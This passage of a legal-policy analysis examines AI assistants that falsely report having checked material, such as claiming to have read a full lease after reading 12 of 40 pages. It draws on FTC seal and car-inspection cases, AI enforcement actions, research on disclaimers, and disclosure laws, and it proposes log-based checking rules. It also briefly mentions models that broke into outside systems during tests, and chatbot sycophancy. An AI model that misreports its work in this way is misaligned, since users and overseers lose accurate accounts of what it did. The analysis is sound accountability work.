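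TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that these were less than 10% of the annual reviews due in that period. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal* (2014), he said that most of these clients had two-year contracts and were reviewed at each renewal. That is a fair point about how much harm the company did, but it does not make true TRUSTe's public claim that it rechecked every company every year.

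This case should make AI companies uncomfortable. The hypothetical assistant that makes 2,500 false reports in 100,000 reviews a month has a failure rate of 2.5%, well below the 10% that Babel was defending, but it would exceed TRUSTe's seven-year total in less than two weeks.

### "We check it, so you don't have to"

General Motors advertised used cars sold through its dealers as having passed a "172-Point Vehicle Inspection", adding, "And we do check it all." The FTC's *In the Matter of General Motors LLC* (2016) alleges that GM advertised inspected cars without clearly telling buyers that some had unrepaired safety recalls, including one for an ignition switch defect that could affect the brakes, steering and airbags. It does not accuse the dealers of skipping the inspection. GM's inspection checklist had a line for "open recalls", with boxes for pass and fail.

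Some listings on GM's website also previewed the car's history report. These previews often showed when a car had no open recall, but often left out the recall when there was one. An assistant would do something similar if it listed the pages it had opened whenever it had read them all and otherwise said nothing about coverage.

Jim Koons and Lithia, two large dealership groups, made similar claims. Koons promised a "rigorous and extensive quality inspection" by certified mechanics, and Lithia promised an "exhaustive 160-checkpoint" inspection. In December 2016 the FTC announced settlements with CarMax and two other retailers on the same grounds. CarMax had disclosed the recalls in one television commercial, but only in tiny, blurry white text that stayed on screen for about three seconds.

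Federal law allowed dealers to sell used cars with open recalls, so the FTC could not object to the sales themselves. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Concerning Auto Recall Advertising Cases* (2016) explains that the cases rested on a theory of half-truth. A buyer who hears about a 172-point inspection is likely to believe that it included repairs for any open recalls, and a seller who encourages that belief has to correct it.

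The dealers could keep advertising their inspections if, beside the claim, they put a clear notice that cars might have open recalls and explained how to check. Consumer groups thought the notice "virtually meaningless" because it would not tell buyers whether a particular car had an open recall.

In a footnote to its statement, the FTC warned that a dealer that gave the notice could still mislead people by claiming to have inspected specific cars when it had not. A dealer could also mislead by saying that a car "may" have a recall when it knew that the car did. Both points apply to assistants. A general notice that an assistant may miss things would not correct the statement "I reviewed the full lease". It would also be a poor substitute for telling the tenant about 28 unread pages when the deployer's software has recorded which pages the model received.

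### Express and implied claims in the older cases

The FTC did not say which of these claims were express. It usually says that a company made a claim "expressly or by implication", so it does not have to choose. Most of these claims are easy enough to classify as express or implied.

ControlScan expressly claimed, in the pop-up for its "Privacy Protected" seal, that it had reviewed the shop's privacy statement and practices. GM and Lithia also made express claims. GM said "we do check it all", and Lithia said "We inspect everything from the tires and the brakes to suspension". An AI assistant that says "I reviewed the full lease" is making a claim of completeness like GM's.

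ControlScan's date stamp put the word "verified" beside the current date, which implied, without stating it, that someone had looked at the site that day. Tested Green's logo implied an independent evaluation. GM's description of its inspection implied that the inspection dealt with recalls, because the description sounded thorough and omitted the one fact that would have corrected that belief.

TRUSTe's claim is an intermediate case. Its rules required clients to be recertified every year. Read literally, that requirement isn't a report that TRUSTe had done the work. The FTC sensibly treated it as one because TRUSTe was responsible for the recertification and shoppers would take its seal to mean that the client met the rules.

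Since all these companies settled, no judge had to decide whether shoppers took the date stamp to mean a daily check or the inspection to cover recalls. The cases show which implied claims the FTC was prepared to challenge, but they are much weaker evidence of what it could have proved against a company that contested the charges with its own copy test.

### Cases about AI products

The main American cases on the accuracy of AI products began in September 2024. Texas brought one and the FTC brought the others.

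| Company | Advertised claim | What the regulator alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human one | It had never tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's | $193,000, notices to past subscribers, ban on unsupported claims |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | "Severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | No fine, duty to explain such figures |
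| Evolv (2024) | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons in schools and set off alarms for ordinary belongings | Ban on such misrepresentations, right for some schools to cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision (2024) | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked the evidence to say so | Ban on such claims without competent testing |
| Workado (2025) | 98% accuracy at detecting AI-written text | Independent testing found 53% on general-purpose text | Ban on unsupported accuracy claims, notices to customers |

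Most of these cases apply the reasonable-basis rule to companies' marketing claims. In the Workado case, for example, the company had built its detector to classify academic writing but sold it for text of every kind. The FTC did not need to show that any particular customer had received a wrong result.

Two of the cases come closer to verification claims. IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC the images came from about 100,000 people, and the company had used software to create variants of them. That is a false report of work done, which a regulator could disprove from the company's own records. But the claim was about building the product, and people at the company wrote it.

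DoNotPay also advertised a service that would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that the service was not effective. A customer who received a clean report from it would have been in much the same position as the tenant who reads that there is no fee. But the FTC's case was about what DoNotPay had promised the service could do, not about any report it had produced.

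### The hallucination rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. The Texas attorney general concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 through an assurance of voluntary compliance under Texas law.

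Under the agreement, if Pieces advertises such a measure, it must explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it. The same rule would be useful for assistants, because a hallucination rate may not include false reports of checking. For example, a summary might get every fact about a patient right but state that the software reviewed all of the patient's notes when it had received only half of them. If the definition of a hallucination excludes such statements, a company could publish a very low and accurate rate for an assistant that often claims to have read things it has not.

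The FTC's cases against Air AI and Growth Cave are less relevant because they closely resemble ordinary earnings-claim cases. Air AI sold businesses a conversational AI system that was supposed to replace human sales staff, and the FTC sued it in August 2025 over promises about earnings and refunds. Growth Cave sold business opportunities, and the FTC challenged its claims about buyers' earnings and how much of the work AI software would do for them.

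### Italy, Australia and Britain

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, dealt with hallucinations more directly. In June 2025 it announced a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek under the Italian version of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The authority objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly and promptly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case without finding an infringement, because DeepSeek had made binding commitments to improve its warnings, including warnings in Italian.

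Unlike the American cases, the DeepSeek case concerned what people see while using the assistant as well as what advertisements had promised. But it was about missing warnings, and DeepSeek could keep all its commitments even if its chatbot falsely told a user that it had read her file. A commitments decision also leaves open whether the original warnings broke the law.

Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 over Copilot, the AI assistant the company had added to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. The case is about price, not the accuracy of Copilot's answers.

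Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has had the power to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. Its first cases under that power, opened in November 2025, concerned online pricing. The power would suit a case about verification claims well, since the authority could decide for itself whether an assistant's reports matched the logs.

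### The states and "delusional outputs"

Forty-two state attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies in December 2025, urging them to adopt stronger safeguards against "delusional outputs" and "sycophancy", which means flattering or agreeing with users too readily (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026).

A false claim such as "I reviewed the full lease" might well count as a delusional output in the plain sense of the words. But the attorneys general wrote mainly in response to reports that chatbots had encouraged suicide or reinforced the delusions of people who were already unwell. Their letter is also only a request, although they can sue.

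Several of those officials' states have since sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 under its deceptive practices law. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe and "actively downplayed" the product's dangerous errors. On 14 October 2026, a group of states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) lists eight: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so.

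These suits go further than the FTC's earlier AI cases because they focus on the chatbot's conversations, but their theory of deception is familiar. Florida alleges that OpenAI deceived people through its own assurances about ChatGPT, and it cites the harmful answers as evidence that those assurances were false.

### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC has confirmed only the outline of its 2026 investigation. A spokesperson told CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations, but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the FTC had said that it was investigating AI companies as part of a probe that began in the summer. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson confirmed this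 to Curi and said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The contents of the FTC's demands are less certain. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) attributes the details to one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News gave a similar list but credited Curi's report, so both accounts rest on one source. The unnamed person also said, correctly, that the FTC planned to make executives testify.

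The investigation followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, and it seems to be mainly about them. False reports of checking are not among the subjects reported so far. But if the FTC compares the companies' marketing claims about their models' honesty with their internal records, it may find the rates of overclaiming that both developers measure. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

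The FTC uses this kind of investigation to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. The investigation doesn't show that either company has broken the law.

### An assistant's own false report

In these prominent cases, no regulator charged a company because its assistant had falsely reported a check. Such a charge may exist elsewhere. State complaints can be very long, and a false "I've checked" might appear as one example among many in a suit about something else.

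Pennsylvania came fairly close in May 2026, when it sued Character.AI, a service on which people create and talk to chatbot characters. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), a state investigator searched the service for "psychiatry" and talked to a character called Emilie, whose profile described her as a "Doctor of psychiatry". The character claimed to have medical credentials. It had taken part in about 45,500 interactions by mid-April.

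Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over a false statement that a chatbot made about itself and that nobody at the company had written for the occasion. That makes the suit a better model for a case about verification claims than any of the FTC's AI cases, but it differs from such a case in two important ways. First, a false claim to hold a licence is about who is speaking, not what work the speaker has done. Second, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), Pennsylvania relies on its medical licensing rules, so the state may win without showing that anyone was likely to be deceived. Reviewing a lease does not require a licence as practising medicine does, so the tenant's case would have to rest on deception. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada concerned a chatbot's misleading answer to a customer, but the answer was about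 refunds, not the chatbot itself.

The older cases therefore offer the better legal theory for challenging an assistant's false report, and the AI cases show that regulators are willing to pursue AI companies. One objection to combining them is that people designed the seals, while a model composes the assistant's sentences. The FTC specifically alleged that ControlScan and TRUSTe controlled the design of their seals and the content of the pages behind them.

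But ControlScan's date stamp makes the distinction less sharp. The stamp changed every day on every shop's website, so software must have been producing it, without anyone at ControlScan deciding each day to tell shoppers that a particular shop had been verified. The company had set up a system that displayed the claim whether or not a check had taken place, and the FTC held it responsible for the result. An AI company could answer that ControlScan's stamp was bound to be false on most days, because the company never checked daily, whereas an assistant's report is often true. That difference is one of frequency, and TRUSTe's settlement suggests that a company can face enforcement even when most of its checks are genuine.

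The FTC could adapt its first charge against ControlScan with few changes. It would allege that the company had represented, expressly or by implication, that its assistant had read users' uploaded documents in full, when in many instances it had not. For evidence, the FTC would compare a large sample of answers with the action logs. It would not have to find a user who had been harmed, such as a tenant who owed a fee, just as it did not accuse ControlScan of certifying a shop that had then lost its customers' data.

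Regulators haven't brought such a case, possibly because hardly anyone complains. A tenant who never learns which pages the assistant opened has nothing to report, and if she discovers the fee, she will probably blame a wrong answer rather than a false claim to have read the lease. Shoppers couldn't tell what checks were behind ControlScan's seals either, so a lack of complaints need not stop the FTC, but the agency would have to look for cases itself.

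### What the settlements are worth

Nearly all the concluded cases in this section ended in settlements. A consent order is not a ruling that the company broke the law, and the FTC states in its announcements that signing one is not an admission that it did. No trial or appeal tested the FTC's claims about ControlScan's seals, for example. A lawyer looking for rulings would have to go back to cases such as *Kraft* and *Colgate-Palmolive*, in which the companies contested the FTC's claims and lost.

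Three consumer groups went to court to have the used-car orders set aside. They argued that the FTC had in effect told every dealer in the country that it could advertise a car with an open recall as safe, so long as it added a notice. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Consumers for Auto Reliability and Safety v. Federal Trade Commission*, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the groups' first petition in a one-page order in July 2017. It held that the groups could not challenge the orders there because the orders did not apply to them, and that they had not shown that the orders should be treated as a rule. The district court later dismissed their remaining case because they had not shown that the orders would injure their members.

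The FTC argued in that case that its orders were not binding policy. An AI company could cite that argument against the FTC if the agency relied on TRUSTe or ControlScan as settled law.

In practice, the orders may have influenced dealers they did not bind. The consumer groups alleged that AutoNation, which was not under an order, dropped its policy of not selling cars with unrepaired recalls after seeing what the FTC would accept. They also said a trade association planned to tell its members about the orders' requirements and encourage them to comply. Companies read settlements to learn what the regulator will tolerate, and they may do so even when a settlement requires less than the law does.

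Section 5 gives consent orders less force than litigated ones. If the FTC has found a practice deceptive in a contested case, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that knew of the finding and engaged in the same practice. The statute excludes consent orders from that rule, so AI developers would not face penalties for ignoring the TRUSTe order even if the FTC sent each of them a copy.

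At the time of these settlements, a company that signed a consent order could be penalized up to $16,000 for each violation once the order was final. If a court counted every false report as a separate violation, a company whose assistant produced 2,500 a month would face a theoretical maximum of $40 million a month, though courts decide the actual amount and would be unlikely to come close to that. A company whose model still occasionally overclaims might reasonably prefer a trial to signing a promise that its model will never do so again.

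It is also harder for the FTC to obtain money than it was in 2010, when its complaint against ControlScan asked a court to order refunds and the surrender of profits under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that this section does not allow such awards. Companies can still agree to pay, as DoNotPay did. The FTC can also seek refunds through a slower route, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A first case over an assistant's false reports would therefore be more likely to change what the company displays than to compensate the people who relied on the reports.

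Settlements can also be undone, as Rytr's was after the FTC's leadership changed. The TRUSTe settlement is less vulnerable than most. All five commissioners voted to accept it, although one dissented in part, and the idea that a company should not claim to have done a check it skipped has never been especially partisan.

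## Warnings and existing AI disclosure rules

Most AI chat apps display a short notice, usually under the text box, that the assistant can make mistakes. If an assistant falsely told a tenant that it had reviewed her full lease, the company's lawyers would cite that notice. Under American law, a disclaimer can keep a claim from being misleading only if it changes what the claim conveys, and a general warning about mistakes seldom does.

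### When a disclaimer cures a claim

The rule comes from *Removatron International Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1989), a decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a hair-removal machine that cost about $4,000. The machine gripped a hair with tweezers and sent radio-frequency energy down it, which supposedly destroyed the root. The advertisements promised permanent removal and described the machine as "clinically tested". During the sale, the company told buyers that the machine wouldn't work for everyone and that permanent removal took several treatments.

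The court held that a disclaimer must be "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous to change the apparent meaning of the claims" and must leave an accurate impression. Neither of Removatron's disclaimers met this standard. The first only repeated the common assumption that no product works perfectly for everyone. In the second, Removatron told customers when to expect permanent results, which implied that they would get them.

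The warning "can make mistakes" has the same weakness as "won't work for everyone". A useful disclosure directly contradicts the false belief, as in the FTC's order against Removatron, which required future hair-removal advertisements to state that the removal was only temporary.

A disclaimer that contradicts a false claim can confuse consumers if the company keeps making the claim. The First Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Direct Marketing Concepts, Inc* (2010) concerned infomercials claiming that two supplements, Coral Calcium and Supreme Greens, cured cancer and heart disease. The sellers argued that disclaimers had softened these claims by presenting them as the speakers' opinions and denying that the products were meant to cure any disease. The court found almost no evidence that viewers had seen such disclaimers, and thought they wouldn't have helped anyway, because telling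 people that studies prove a cure and then that there is no cure leaves an impression of "nonsense, not clarity".

A disclosure also has to be "clear and conspicuous", which in FTC practice means hard to miss and easy to understand. Mouse Print's *FTC warns sellers to make disclosures clear and conspicuous* (2014), a post on a consumer blog, reproduces FTC advice to put a disclosure close to the claim it qualifies and where people are likely to look. Many chat apps put their warning at the bottom of the page or screen, where, according to the advice, most consumers won't look.

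Moving the notice would not be enough. The FTC warns in its Deception Statement that "pro forma" disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message, and that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. A line in the terms of service is therefore a weak defence, as is a correction that the tenant receives only after giving notice to her landlord.

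### A general warning beside Answer A

In Answer A, an assistant that had opened 12 of the lease's 40 pages told the tenant, "I reviewed the full lease; there is no fee." The notice that the assistant can make mistakes mainly qualifies the claim that there is no fee. It warns her that the assistant may have misunderstood a clause, but gives her no reason to suspect that it never opened page 31. The notice may even make the claim of a full review more reassuring, since knowing that assistants make mistakes gives her more reason to value a complete review.

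Some notices add that users should check important information. This is sensible advice, but a tenant who reads in Answer A that somebody has already checked has less reason to follow it. The warnings that DeepSeek promised the Italian competition authority would have the same weakness, because they are about false information in general.

A better notice, such as "This assistant may read only part of a long document," would address the right subject. Beside Answer A, however, it would create the kind of muddle that the First Circuit described, and the tenant would reasonably believe the sentence about her own lease over the one that appears on every screen. The notice would be more effective with Answer B ("Your lease has no early-termination fee (see clause 14)"), which only implies that the assistant read everything. A prominent line next to that answer might stop her from inferring it.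 A line listing the pages the assistant had read would be better still.

The company's more serious reply is that a reasonable person who uses an assistant every day, and sees its warning hundreds of times, might learn to discount everything the assistant writes, including its accounts of its own work. The FTC considers the public's familiarity with a product, and the judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* relied partly on such warnings when she ruled for OpenAI.

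This reply is somewhat persuasive, particularly for implied claims. But the reader in *Walters* had much more than a general warning to go on, and the tenant doesn't. The argument would also reward a company for making its assistant's unreliability so well known that nobody could reasonably believe the assistant. Companies rarely want customers to be that sceptical. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that organizations that post disclaimers usually also market their assistants as reliable, which can suppress the doubt the disclaimers are supposed to raise.

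A copy test of Answer B, with and without the notice, could show whether the notice works. If the notice barely reduced the share of people who thought the assistant had read the whole lease, it would have failed, however often they had seen it before.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Nobody seems to have run that test. The experiments of the past two years mostly measure how much people rely on AI assistants, not what people believe the assistants read. Even so, the results give companies little reason to expect a general notice to work.

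Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this familiar warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases and then received advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that the other diagnosis was right. Half also saw the prominent warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

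The title overstates the finding a little. The students gave the advice about half the weight people usually give advisers in such experiments, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The margin of error was also wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. A tenant who knows nothing about leases might respond differently from a student with three years of medical training.

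In another experiment, a disclaimer did reduce reliance on AI advice, but it wasn't very useful. Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admissions test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the reminder and the study's two other interventions each made people less likely to follow bad advice in at least some conditions, but generally no better at telling it from good advice. Some participants became more confident after choosing badly.

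That distinction matters more to a consumer than the average level of trust. If a warning makes the tenant doubt every answer equally, she loses the benefit of the good answers, and the warning doesn't help her find the bad one.

Medical disclaimers have produced mixed results too. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented conversations about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Disclaimers were associated with more willingness to seek a second opinion in some scenarios but not in others. This is weak evidence, because an AI system wrote the scenarios, the wording of the disclaimers varied, and the researchers didn't vary disclaimers independently of accuracy and tone.

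A warning can also change what people think of an assistant without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but they were just as convinced that they had been right and no more willing to make amends. Flattery affects how people feel about themselves, so the finding may not apply to a factual claim, such as one about page counts. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether "may make mistakes" notices have the same limits.

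Specific information about where an AI system fails seems to work better than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on people using AI to complete tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they cite, users who were told where a particular system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task.

Sources can help as well. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that explanations made people rely more on an AI model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Li and Aral, however, found that broken and invented links raise trust as much as valid ones. A plausible explanation for both findings is that a source protects people who can open it and see that it doesn't support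 the answer, but only reassures everyone else. "See clause 14" would help a tenant who turned to clause 14, but it still wouldn't direct her to page 31.

### What the disclosure statutes reveal

Lawmakers have passed many laws that require AI companies to disclose information. The table groups the main ones by what the company must disclose.

| Law | What the company must reveal | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
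| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | That the user is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | That the customer is dealing with AI, if the customer asks; in some high-risk dealings with licensed professions, without being asked | May 2024, narrowed May 2025 |
| California's bot law | That a bot is a bot, where hiding it is meant to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote | July 2019 |
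| California's companion chatbot law | That a companion chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might be misled | January 2026 |
| Maine's chatbot law | That a chatbot used in trade is not human, if a reasonable consumer might be misled | September 2025 |
| New York's AI companion law | That the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours | November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | That content is AI-generated, through a machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
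| California's AI Transparency Act | That images, video or audio are AI-generated | 2 August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | A summary of the data used to train the model | January 2026 |
| Colorado's revised AI act | That an automated system took part in an important decision about someone | January 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it gave companies whose content-generating systems were already on the market four extra months to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content, a period that ended on 2 December. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the extension did not cover the other transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with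 AI. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Commission has also published guidelines on Article 50 and that there is a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content.

Some disclosure laws require that people be told when they are talking to a machine, so that they don't confide in or buy from a chatbot they take to be a person. The tenant knew she was using AI, because she opened an AI app and uploaded a file to it. Article 50(1) may therefore not require a notice, and the Californian and New York companion laws are aimed at chatbots that offer companionship, not document review. An assistant could comply with all of these laws by writing, "I'm an AI system. I reviewed the full lease; there is no fee," even if it had not reviewed the full lease.

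An experiment timed for the start of Article 50 suggests that such a notice adds little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. The conversation moved support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label modelled on the EU's design. Nearly everyone in both groups knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

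A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The shift fell to 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied persuasion, and their results can't separate the effects of revealing the aim, the method and the concealment. Still, the useful disclosure gave people a fact about their particular conversation that they couldn't have guessed, which for the tenant would be the number of pages.

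Under Utah's law, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. This provision matters more here than the law's disclosure duty. It rules out the argument, familiar from *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, that a chatbot is responsible for its own statements.

Content provenance rules deal with where content came from. They are meant for fake photographs, cloned voices and articles that pass as human work. California's act applies to systems with more than a million monthly users and doesn't cover text, so it has no bearing on an answer about a lease. The European marking duty does cover text, but a mark on Answer A would establish only that a model wrote "I reviewed the full lease", and the tenant already knew a model wrote it. If a company ever denied that the words came from its system, the mark might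 be useful evidence against it.

Article 50 requires publishers of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Human review can therefore help replace the label, but the article doesn't require anyone to tell readers what the reviewer looked at.

Under AB 2013, developers publish a general description of the datasets used to train their models. A user might learn from this description that a model was trained on property contracts, but not whether it read the contract she uploaded, because the developer wrote the description long before she uploaded it.

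Colorado's revised act, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers automated systems that help decide such things as who gets a job, a loan or a home. If a landlord used one to screen the tenant's application, the act could entitle her to know about it. Knowing that a system played a part in a refusal is useful, but it doesn't tell her whether the system opened all of her payslips. The act doesn't cover the assistant that reads her lease, because that assistant makes no decision about her.

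### A law about what an answer implies

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that indicate or imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice when none is. Unlike the rules above, it doesn't require a notice. The ban covers a system's "advertising or functionality", so it applies to what a chatbot writes to a patient as well as what the company writes about the chatbot. Companies that develop or deploy AI systems are both covered. Each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation, and the boards that license health professions can enforce the law.

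AB 489 therefore settles, for one narrow subject, several questions that the parties to a section 5 case about Answer A would have to argue. An implied claim is enough to violate the law, and it can appear in the AI's output. The company is responsible for the claim even though a model composed the words. A general notice that the user is talking to an AI doesn't cure the claim, because the law has no exception for such notices.

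Like Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, though, AB 489 is mostly about false claims to hold a licence. A chatbot violates it by saying "I'm a dermatologist", but not by saying "I examined all six of your photographs" when it received only two. The two kinds of claim can overlap. If an app tells a patient that her results "have been clinically reviewed", she may well infer that a doctor or nurse looked at them, so the statement implies both a licence and a check. AB 489 could plausibly reach that statement, but it would not cover a claim that a lease had been "legally reviewed".

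One objection to laws of this kind is that implied claims are hard to define, and that a company can't police everything its model's output might imply. AB 489 reduces this problem by building on existing rules about protected titles, such as "M.D.", which give companies a fairly definite list to filter for. Claims to have read something take many more forms, although a deployer can at least check the express ones against its own log.

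### Whether any rule requires an assistant to report what it inspected

None of the laws in the table requires an assistant to state which pages, files or sources it inspected. Rules in regulated professions come closer, but they place the duty on human professionals or licensed firms, and usually require them to do the work rather than describe it to the customer.

In finance, American investment advisers owe their clients a duty of care, which includes investigating an investment well enough not to base advice on incomplete information. An adviser who recommended a fund after an AI tool had read only a tenth of the prospectus could breach that duty, but no rule requires the tool to report how much it read. Lenders have a more specific obligation under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they turn someone down because of a credit report, they must name the agency that supplied it. This identifies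 a document the lender consulted, but the requirement applies only after a refusal, and a lender could comply in full even if its software had skipped half the report.

In health care, California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to put a notice on AI-written messages to patients about their clinical information, with instructions for reaching a human. A clinic can omit the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This is one of the few laws that tie a disclosure to checking, since a patient who knows the rule could infer from a missing notice that somebody checked the message. But the professional only has to review the message, so the patient still doesn't learn whether the AI had read her whole record before writing it.

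The closest match is in guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2022 on software that advises doctors. To stay outside the rules for medical devices, such software must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations. The agency therefore suggested that the software show relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted input data. A message such as "two of the five scans did not load" would be very like a checking disclosure. But the guidance isn't binding, and it concerns software for professionals, who are better placed than patients to notice a gap.

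In **law**, courts have punished lawyers who filed AI-generated citations to cases that don't exist. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges have treated these as failures of professional verification, not as excusable errors by a tool. Some judges have gone further, including Judge Brantley Starr in Texas, who in 2023 began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human would check whatever it had drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The lawyer must make this express claim of verification and faces penalties if it is false, while the company that sold the lawyer an assistant certifies nothing. No one owes such a duty to the tenant who consulted an assistant to avoid paying a lawyer.

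The AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to log events automatically, and companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and an assistant that helps with leases probably isn't one. The logs are meant to help the company and the authorities trace what went wrong, and the Act doesn't require anyone to show users the relevant entries alongside the answer.

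That leaves the tenant with the general law on deception. It prohibits Answer A and probably Answer B, but it doesn't require the deployer to give her Answer C, the one that lists the pages. A deployer could also comply by having its assistant give the honest but unhelpful reply that it can't say whether her lease has a fee.

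## Obligations to disclose what was checked

A legislature or regulator could require a checking disclosure, which tells users what an assistant did and did not inspect. Here are six possible duties, starting with the one that would require the least disclosure:

1. An answer contains no verification claim unless the action log holds a matching event.
2. An answer about a document comes with a coverage statement, such as "read 12 of 40 pages".
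3. The user can open the log.
4. The software signs a receipt for every tool call.
5. The company keeps its logs for a set period so that regulators can inspect them.
6. The company measures how often its assistant overclaims and publishes the rate.

Most of these duties build on existing ideas. The first resembles Pan's advice that ordinary code should fill in a "verified" field, and the fourth comes from Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026). The European AI Act will require log-keeping for high-risk systems, and developers already report some measures of overclaiming in their system cards. Treating all six as duties owed to consumers is illustrative, as are the procedure and error rates that follow.

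### No claim without a matching event

Suppose the assistant has drafted Answer A: "I reviewed the full lease; there is no fee." Before the tenant sees it, the deployer's software takes four steps:

1. It extracts each verification claim and notes the action, the object and the extent. Here they are a review, the lease and all 40 pages.
2. It looks for matching events in the action log, or in the model's input if there was no tool call. It finds that pages 1 to 12 reached the model.
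3. It keeps the claim if the events cover all of it, narrows the claim if they cover part, and removes it if they cover none. "I reviewed the full lease" becomes "I read pages 1 to 12".
4. It applies the same limit to any conclusion that rests on the claim. "There is no fee" becomes "I found no fee there".

The result is Answer C. Without the last step, the tenant would still see an unqualified statement that there is no fee. Deleting the claim of a full review but leaving the conclusion unchanged would turn an express false claim into an implied one.

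Answer B ("Your lease has no early-termination fee (see clause 14)") is harder to check. If clause 14 is on page 6, the citation matches the log and a simple program would approve the answer. The program also needs a rule that treats "there is no X in this document" as a claim about the whole document. Basu has a category for claims of absence and tests them by confirming that the tool call came back empty. That test is too weak for a lease, because a keyword search for "fee" would miss a "surrender charge". The program also needs a record of how much text the assistant covered and how.

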